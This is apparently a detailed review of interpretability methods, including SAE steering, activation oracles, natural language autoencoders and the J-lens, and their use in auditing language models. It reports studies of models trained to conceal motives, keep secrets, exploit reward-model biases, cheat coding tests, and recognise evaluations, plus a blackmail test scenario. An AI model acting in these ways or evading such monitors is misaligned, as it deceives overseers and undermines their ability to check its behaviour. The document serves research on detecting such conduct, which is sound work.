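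The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the other methods' averages include all the concepts. In a separate random sample of latents, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. A high average on the remaining concepts doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a missing one. The output score is still useful, because it takes about six seconds per latent and shows in advance which ones are unlikely to work.

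*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activity correlates best with the target behaviour are not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions are similar to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, so the paper recommends including latents that have split off from the same concept.

### The 2026 rebuttal

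In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen went further, claiming in their full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's activity in a post predicted the tag. They discarded rare tags, as well as any latent with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches.

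On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench and much higher than SAEs had, but still lower than prompting.

The comparison with LoRA isn't fair, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test it on the new tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, possibly because "baseball" is easier for a model to use than a long description of a latent, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Keeping only the 50 best matches also selects concepts that the SAE represents well. Prompting was the only other method they tested on the tags, and it beat the SAEs, so the results don't support the title.

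These results do support the weaker claim that AxBench underestimated SAEs by relying on poor labels. On the concept score alone, SAE steering nearly matched prompting. Better-worded labels can't explain all of the improvement, because the selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. The output score made only a modest difference here, so most of the improvement came from matching latents to tags. The result also held at a layer not used to develop the method. However, the researchers did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

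The choice of steering strength probably doesn't explain the difference. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they chose it separately for each latent, whereas AxBench used one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues write that in AxBench they too chose the strength separately for every concept.

Their complaint about the judge is better founded. When they steered a model with a latent for "training" and asked it to draw a house out of text characters, it built the house from the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. The judge scored the drawing 0 on whether it included the concept. Errors like this would lower SAEs' scores, but they could lower other methods' scores too.

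Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it much for production. They value it more for checking labels. A latent's activity might match a label only because of some peculiarity of the dataset, and steering tests for that independently. It is useful for this even when prompting is better at changing the model's behaviour.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

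In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with clearer latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and ranked them by interpretability score on SAEBench and by steering score on AxBench.

Kendall's τ between the interpretability and steering rankings was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's τ is the share of SAE pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.30 means that the more interpretable SAE is also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

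The relationship between an SAE's interpretability score and its usefulness for steering was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at about 50 active latents. At 520 and 820 active latents, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero. An interpretability score is therefore a poor basis for choosing an SAE for steering, especially among dense SAEs.

Wang and colleagues also propose their own way to choose latents. They amplify a latent and measure how much this raises or lowers the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. Choosing the latents with the largest change improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over choosing them by output score. Among the latents chosen this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared. This makes some sense, because the interpretability score doesn't measure the effect of amplifying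 a latent.

### Removing knowledge

Researchers have also tried to use SAEs for unlearning by finding the latents for a dangerous subject and switching them off or pushing them below zero. The results have been discouraging, and they contributed to Smith and colleagues' decision to deprioritise SAE research.

The defects described earlier make it especially difficult to remove a concept, because removal has to deal with all of it, whereas one latent that contains most of it may be enough for steering towards it. Suppose an activation contains a concept at strength 3. The concept's main latent accounts for 2 of this, a more specific latent has absorbed 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is in the reconstruction error. Switching off the main latent leaves 1 for later layers to use. Setting it to −1 would cancel the rest on this input. But on another input, where the main latent accounts for the whole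 concept, this would push the concept below zero and might damage unrelated abilities.

Suppressing a narrow behaviour is easier. In a 2024 project that Wu and colleagues mention, Karvonen and others used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text searches, in its code. They reported that no other method gave a better trade-off between control and preserving the model's abilities. But suppressing this behaviour doesn't require removing the model's knowledge of regular expressions. Editing activations also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the edit can restore the original behaviour.

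## How do models trained to describe activations in prose work?

A lens's ranked words and a list of SAE latents don't show how the concepts relate, even when every latent is labeled accurately. Researchers have therefore trained language models to take in an activation and describe it in prose, which can express those relations. One such description might be that the model has identified the web-spinning animal as a spider and is about to give its number of legs. These descriptions are easy to read, but many of their details are false.

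### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo by hinting at a secret word without saying it. The oracle can identify both the model's goal and the secret word from the model's activations.

The training is supervised, so it needs questions with known answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists the usual data: conversations with questions about them, yes-or-no classification tasks, and web text in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the activations. It also describes why oracles are hard to evaluate. An oracle that reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that can score as well as one that reads what the model has worked out for itself.

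The question itself can also cause an oracle to give a wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that simple rewording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When they asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, one oracle output a made-up reason about memorable brand names.

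### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026 to avoid needing questions and answers. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. In an NLA, one language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried information about the original.

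The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token, and the activation replaces that token's input vector. The verbaliser then describes the activation in four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned matrix and vector convert the reconstructor's own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

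For a description *z* of an activation *h*, with reconstruction *R*(*z*), training tries to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The activations are all scaled to length 1. Suppose *h* is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from the description, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If it produces (1, 0), the error is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients don't pass through a choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning instead. In the open-model version, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error, such as −0.08 or −0.80. Training then makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

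Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start, because a verbaliser that is just a copy of the model has never been trained on activations in place of words and writes nonsense. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the features a language model would be using to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut-off, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

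The warm start typically gives a variance explained of 0.3–0.4, on the scale used for SAEs. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6–0.8 for NLAs on three Claude models.

Nothing in the loss requires readable English, so the two models could end up using a code. In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the other safeguard, a KL penalty that grows as the verbaliser's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. Training therefore favours a strange way of writing only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

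The safeguards seem to work so far. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French only slightly lowered the variance explained. However, writing quality declined during training.

### Editing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a likely rhyme about a rabbit.

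To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original's reconstruction from the edited one's. With Δ as the difference, they changed the activation at the line break to

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to matter for planning.

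The edited description contained "mouse", so the edit might just have promoted that word, but another experiment makes this less likely. A system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did.

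Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the choice, but point out that a representation of the task's instructions would respond to steering in the same way. The behaviour is also fragile, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

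Successful steering doesn't confirm the rest of a description either. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, shows that the description of the carrot couplet also quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that wasn't in the prompt.

### How often the descriptions are false

Researchers call such inventions confabulation. To measure it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the NLA's claims about that text and check them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, given a passage about a dynasty, the NLA might name a king the passage never mentions.

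Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found worse rates in the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. The text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the descriptions' claims. This measure can count correct claims about the model's plans as unsupported, such as a claim that it will rhyme with "rabbit" when the word hasn't appeared yet. The descriptions also contained a lot of real information, since another model that saw only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time.

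More training doesn't stop these models from making false claims. In Anthropic's work, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of claims judged true fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

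Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA whose warm start used deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. One possible reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters most for reconstruction. Another is that the false claims are systematic. If every text about dogs gets a description about cats, the reconstructor can learn to turn "cats" into the activation for dogs.

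Šekrst and Geld object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and the description could still be incorrect. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released NLA by checking which description's reconstruction came closest to the real activation. The activation's own description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with copies of itself in which one claim had been made false, it gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, which with 35 cases is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The test assumes that the unedited description is true, but many such descriptions already contain false claims, which may have made the result less clear.

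Changing the training reward can reduce confabulation. Lek and colleagues give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and reward descriptions that help it remove the noise. This can reward partial information that the usual loss ignores. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) or (0,−1). A description that rules out the last two is informative, but the average of the first two is still zero, so the best single guess is no better than before. With the noisy copy, the same description helps the reconstructor. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the new reward cut the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 78% to 61%, with little change in how useful the descriptions were.

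In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) instead used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. They did this only in a short final phase, because longer use made the descriptions vague.

### How to read a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes rather than individual details. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens, because recurring claims were more often true in their tests. A reader can check claims about the text against the text, and should confirm anything important with another method. Deleting a claim to see whether the reconstruction gets worse is a weak test. Deleting a true claim worsens the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to settle individual cases.

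They could test these rules only on claims about the input, where the right answer is known. For example, a claim that the model suspects a trick may recur at ten tokens and still be wrong, and nobody has measured how often such recurring claims are wrong.

### Cost and ease of use

| | J-lens | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 10 to 1,000 prompts | Training on about a billion tokens or more | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two language models |
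| Work per activation | One matrix multiplication, then the unembedding | One pass through a small encoder | About 500 generated tokens |
| Layers covered | All, from one fitting | One | One |
| Output | Ranked tokens | Latents that need labels | Prose |

Reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 576 GPU-hours, for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so users have to choose which tokens to read.

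*NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a small penalty on length made descriptions 28% shorter with almost no change in variance explained. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of several neighbouring activations. This helped reveal that a model had made up a long passage, but made it harder to find a secret word that showed mainly at one position. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NLA can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on, though reconstruction got noticeably worse for the largest model tested.

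Neuronpedia hosts several NLAs that anyone can try. Lin and Chanin found the one for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model workable for simple concepts, but they couldn't reproduce the rhyme planning with it.

An NLA's output needs no labelling, and another language model can search or summarise thousands of descriptions. But users can't trace a sentence back to a particular part of the activation, as they can with a probe's direction or an SAE latent. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may also make inferences from the activation and include them in the description as if the activation contained them.

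### Do the descriptions add anything to the text?

People can often answer the questions used to evaluate NLAs from the input text alone, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge about their own tests. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that on some tasks, earlier methods of this kind seemed to provide nothing beyond what the describing model could get from the input.

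In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on behaviour from mostly real conversations. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30. For many such cases, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Also giving it an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE did not improve its predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

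The tools influenced the answers, but the cases where they misled or missed the relevant information offset those where they helped. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly presented the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This is a serious weakness for explaining why a model did something, but the same kinds of tool have helped in audits of models that researchers trained to hide a behaviour.

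Bazzani and Mossing have the best evidence that descriptions can add information. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 phrasings, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. It therefore seems to represent information that it doesn't report, although the verbaliser may have inferred some of it.

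Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either, so using a stronger model is a better way to learn about the author. But this doesn't show what Qwen itself represents, and a developer studying its most capable model may have no stronger one to use.

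## Which method helps most in auditing a model's hidden reasoning?

An audit is an investigation into whether a model has undesired behaviours or aims, including ones it doesn't admit to when asked. The auditor can be a person or an investigator agent, which is a language model that questions the target model, uses tools to read its activations and writes a report. Auditors first need a hypothesis about what is wrong and then evidence that confirms or refutes it, and a tool can be good for finding one but poor for finding the other.

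An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a user who wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the conversation, its descriptions mentioned a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka" appeared. This suggested that the model was relying too heavily on weak cues about the user's native language. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They later found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, which was the best evidence for the hypothesis the NLA had supplied.

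### Eighteen claims about six transcripts

The most direct comparison of the J-lens, SAEs and NLAs is in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues gave an investigator agent six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and asked it to judge whether 18 claims about what the model had been representing in them were true. The agent could pick any token and see the J-lens's top 25 words, an NLA description or an SAE reading for the activation there. It attempted each claim ten times with each tool. A language model then marked each answer out of ten, giving half the marks for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence.

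| Transcript | Claims | J-lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds material for blackmail, declines to use it and never mentions a test | 1 | Similar | Similar |
| The model writes a couplet that ends in "rabbit" | 4 | Similar | Similar |
| A rigged calculator returns 492, and the model reports its own answer, 491 | 4 | Similar | Similar |
| The model repeatedly works out 24 but keeps writing 48 | 3 | Similar | Similar |
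| The model answers an English message in Russian | 3 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| The prompt rewards even numbers, the user asks for an odd one, and the model answers 42 | 3 | 4.5 | 10.0 |

On the first four transcripts, the J-lens agent did slightly better than the NLA agent. It also did modestly better than the SAE agent on four claims and worse on one. This is a good result for a tool that needs far fewer resources than an NLA.

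One claim about the last transcript concerned whether the model registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal, and whether it suspected a test. The J-lens returned words such as "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called "suggestive but far from conclusive". One claim about the Russian transcript was that the model represented the user as Russian before it reached "vodka". The J-lens returned no words related to Russian at the positions before "vodka", so the agent answered that the claim was false.

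The agent lost marks for that answer because it disagreed with the NLA. The answers marked as correct all came from findings that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made with their NLA, so the NLA agent's high scores mainly show that it could repeat those findings. If three of the 18 findings were wrong, an agent with a perfect tool would lose marks on all three, while an NLA agent could get full marks by making the same mistakes. The choice of claims also favours the NLA, because anything it missed was unlikely to become a claim, even if another tool would have revealed it.

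Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some of their findings by other means. For the rigged calculator, an attribution graph built from SAE features also indicated that the model had worked out its answer before it received the tool's result. But a claim can be more specific than the check that supports it. The "champagne" test shows that the model didn't need the word "vodka" to answer in Russian, but not that it already represented the user as Russian at the earlier tokens.

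The comparison may also underrate the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues showed the agent only one layer, to match the NLA, although a J-lens can read every layer. The agent's instructions recommended giving more weight to ideas that appear in several layers, but it couldn't identify those ideas from one layer.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda finds the NLA-based answers plausible but isn't confident that they are right, and he expects the comparison to be noisy but roughly informative. He doesn't know whether the J-lens, the agent's set-up or the answers caused the two low scores. One possible cause he raises is that reward hacking is hard to express in single tokens, since "reward" could mean many things.

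### A model with a hidden motive

Researchers train a model to misbehave so that they know what an auditor should find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and its scores can be wrong.

The variant was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploit errors in reward models. Noticing the behaviours themselves, such as chocolate in every recipe, was not enough.

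In an earlier auditing game, three of four human teams found such a motive, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The tools included SAEs, but Marks, who helped run the game, later wrote that semantic search was a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages in the training data by their meaning instead of their exact words. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than he had realised.

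In later experiments, agents found the motive when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the SAE might be a complicated way of searching for incriminating data. If so, an auditor would need the model's training data to train a useful SAE, and could search that data directly instead.

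They trained both their SAE and their NLA on general text that didn't include the invented documents. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. It could always talk to the target model, and the researchers varied its other tools:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the tools |
|---|---|
| None | Agents with NLAs won 12–15% of the time, and those without won less than 3% |
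| Data from every stage of training | NLAs raised the win rate, but SAEs did not |
| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents | Search alone did well, and NLAs gave no benefit |

The win rates in the first row come from Anthropic's plain-language account. Agents that could search only the first stage of the data did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with all the data assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there, while those limited to the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

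The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's descriptions sometimes labelled a behaviour as a known reward-model bias, and in a separate check some mentioned the Oxford study. These labels were the main advantage of NLAs, which didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found.

Even with an NLA, agents without training data failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on the layer, and the researchers chose one where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know the answer may not know which layer to choose.

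The NLA's information may also not have come from the activations it was given. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge from the invented documents. An activation might have prompted it to mention the Oxford study without containing that information. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to discover the motive, but it weakens the evidence that the target model was representing reward models at that moment.

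Gurnee and colleagues also tried the J-lens on a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, and the words it returned included "reward" and "bias". They read the output themselves instead of giving it to agents, so there is no success rate to compare with the NLA's. Nanda was very impressed, because the task had taken many researchers a while. But he warns that this sort of training can make a model represent the narrow subject it was trained on all the time, which would make that subject unusually easy to find.

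### Models trained to keep a secret

Other researchers have trained models to hide a single fact. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the model plays Taboo, giving hints about a secret word. The logit lens often gave the secret word a high probability in the middle and late layers. When the word was "smile", an SAE latent for it was strongly active on several of the hint tokens.

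This shows that the tools can find a hidden word, but an auditor might have guessed it from the hints. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared the tools with methods that use only the model's text. They trained one group of models to play Taboo, another to follow a coded instruction without revealing it, and a third to answer as if they knew the user's gender while denying that they did. They used a smaller language model as the auditor, told it what kind of secret to look for, and had it guess the secret from one exchange and the output of one tool.

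An SAE can have many active latents on a single prompt, most of them irrelevant to the secret. Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

average strength on the chosen tokens × log(1 / frequency)

where frequency is the fraction of tokens in a large body of text that activate the latent. With natural logarithms, a latent with strength 2 that is active on 10% of tokens scores 2 × 2.3 = 4.6. One with strength 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores 5 × 0.69 = 3.5, so the weaker but rarer latent ranks higher.

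On ordinary prompts, both the logit lens and the SAEs improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Lists of tokens helped more than written descriptions of latents, which were often too broad for secrets this specific. Readings from the original models, which had no secrets, didn't help the auditor and sometimes made the guesses worse. The exception was the coded instructions, some of which the original model could already decode. The useful information therefore came mostly from the secret-keeping models, not from the tools' tendency to return plausible words.

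When the prompts asked the models to reveal their secrets, text-only methods did best. The most effective ones, which had the model continue text that someone else had started, succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender. The logit lens and SAEs also helped in those two settings, but less. A model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so the secret may not be in the activations during the refusal. Nearly every method failed on the Taboo models in this test.

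The first draft of this study was much more favourable to the interpretability tools. The Taboo and gender models there had been trained only on data related to their secrets, which biased their activations towards the secrets whatever the prompt. Adding ten times as much unrelated chat data removed most of the tools' advantage on Taboo. Nanda, who co-wrote this study, raises the same concern about the model with the reward-model motive. The concern applies to any audit test that uses a model with narrow extra training.

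### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A real auditor often doesn't know what kind of secret to look for. *AuditBench* recreates this problem with 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method gave them evasive answers to imitate, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. The combinations produce 56 models.

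The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and use one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three used only text. In each, a second language model wrote many varied inputs and returned the target's responses in bulk. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles did better, beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. The benchmark didn't include the J-lens or NLAs.

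The next table shows the average change in success, in percentage points, from adding each of five tools that read or edit activations: the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confessing | Stricter training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From demonstrations | Roughly 0 | −3.8 |

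The tools helped only with the models that were easiest to audit. Testing only those models would have suggested that reading activations is useful. Nobody knows which type of model is most like a future one that conceals its aims without being trained to, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on every type.

SAEs did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. On one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With an SAE, it saw latents related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked follow-up questions, and succeeded in eight runs. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two text-only tools.

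In another case, the agent didn't use a good clue from the SAE. The model wrote code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. SAE latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions were active, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The agent could easily have checked whether the model was cheating on tests, but it first had to think of that possibility.

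This helps explain why the same tools looked better in Cywiński and colleagues' study. An auditor who knows that the secret is a word or a gender only has to look for it in the list, while one who starts with no hypothesis has to work out which of many active concepts matters. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do this better, so the *AuditBench* results depend on the agent as well as the tools.

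### Measuring awareness of a test

Auditors also want to know whether a model recognises a situation as a test, because it may behave better in tests than in real use. This recognition sometimes appears in the model's written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA to look for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a language model read the NLA's descriptions of them. They counted Opus 4.6 as aware of being tested in that transcript if at least one description suggested a test.

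By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports signs of this awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real Claude.ai conversations.

Because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, rare errors can add up. If the method wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts from a model that suspected nothing. The method flagged two of the 50 real coding sessions that the researchers used as a control, which gives some idea of the actual rate. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. Sampling can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said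 it suspected a test.

Gurnee and colleagues built a simpler measure from the J-lens. At a given token, they take the average log-probability the lens assigns to "fictional" and "simulation", subtract the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and average the difference over the middle layers. If the two test words average −7 and the unrelated words average −10 at each of these layers, the score is 3. Subtracting the unrelated words' average corrects for activations where the lens gives ordinary words unusually high or low probabilities.

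They compared this J-lens score with NLA results at the start of about 94,000 of Opus 4.6's turns in automated audits. The NLA method had flagged 198 of these turns, or 0.2%. Against a sample of 594 unflagged turns, the J-lens score had an AUC of 0.853, so a flagged turn scored higher than an unflagged one in about 85% of pairs.

Because flagged turns are so rare, a score with an AUC of 0.853 would still produce many false alarms. If the scores of flagged and unflagged turns follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught half of the 198 flagged turns would also catch about 7% of the others, or roughly 6,500 turns. Fewer than one in 60 of the caught turns would be turns the NLA had flagged. The score is therefore better for comparing whole sets of transcripts than for deciding whether the model recognised a test in a particular turn.

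### Why agreement between tools isn't proof

The AUC measures how well the J-lens agrees with the NLA, and neither is known to be right. If two tools each make a mistake 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If the mistakes have the same cause, both could be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement would add no evidence beyond what one tool gives.

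The J-lens and the NLA could easily make some of the same mistakes, because both read the model's activations and, as Nanda points out, both rely on how the model represents its vocabulary. Suppose Opus 4.6 registers that an email in the blackmail test reads like fiction but draws no conclusion about why. The J-lens would show "fictional", and an NLA might describe a constructed scenario. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "fictional" could also appear during an ordinary conversation about novels.

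Experiments that change the model's situation give better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from representing a test. In each experiment, their measure generally moved as expected. Gurnee and colleagues repeated these experiments with their own score. Steering moved the score in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered it on all 11, although the drop was statistically significant on only eight. In the comparison with real use, however, only 12 of 16 evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions, and only ten scored higher than ordinary conversations.

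These results make it more likely that both measures track something related to awareness, but they don't rule out the fiction explanation. A more realistic prompt gives the model less reason to suspect a test, and it also reads less like fiction.

Auditors can also suppress the suspected representation and see whether the model behaves differently. Gurnee and colleagues found an SAE latent that was most active on scientific and technical prose, which suggested a label such as "technical writing". Reading its direction through the J-lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" instead. In the blackmail test, suppressing this latent cut the number of responses in which the model openly called the scenario a test from 28 to 10 out of 50. This supports the J-lens reading of the latent over the label based on the text that activated it most.

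It is weaker evidence about what the model believes. Nanda objects to similar experiments with J-lens vectors because the intervention might only make the model less likely to write certain words. Simply banning those words from its output might also reduce how often it mentions a test. Once a model writes that a scenario looks fake, that sentence can influence everything it writes afterwards, so changing the words could change its behaviour even if its initial assessment stayed the same.

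### How auditors can use the readings

Nanda thinks the J-lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. He would run it early in an investigation and treat an interesting word as some, but not conclusive, evidence that the concept matters. If the J-lens suggested that a model had recognised a test without saying so, he would be moderately more confident that the model had. He wouldn't be surprised if the J-lens didn't help in a particular investigation, but says the same is true of almost every interpretability technique.

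Nanda expects many false positives, both from the J-lens and from people misreading its words, and wants more data on how common they are. He is particularly doubtful about using it to monitor for hidden deception. Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" in the J-lens readings of a model trained to write malicious code, but Nanda doesn't consider this strong evidence that the lens is useful in practice. A monitor would also have to avoid flagging, for example, an honest model that discusses a magic trick.

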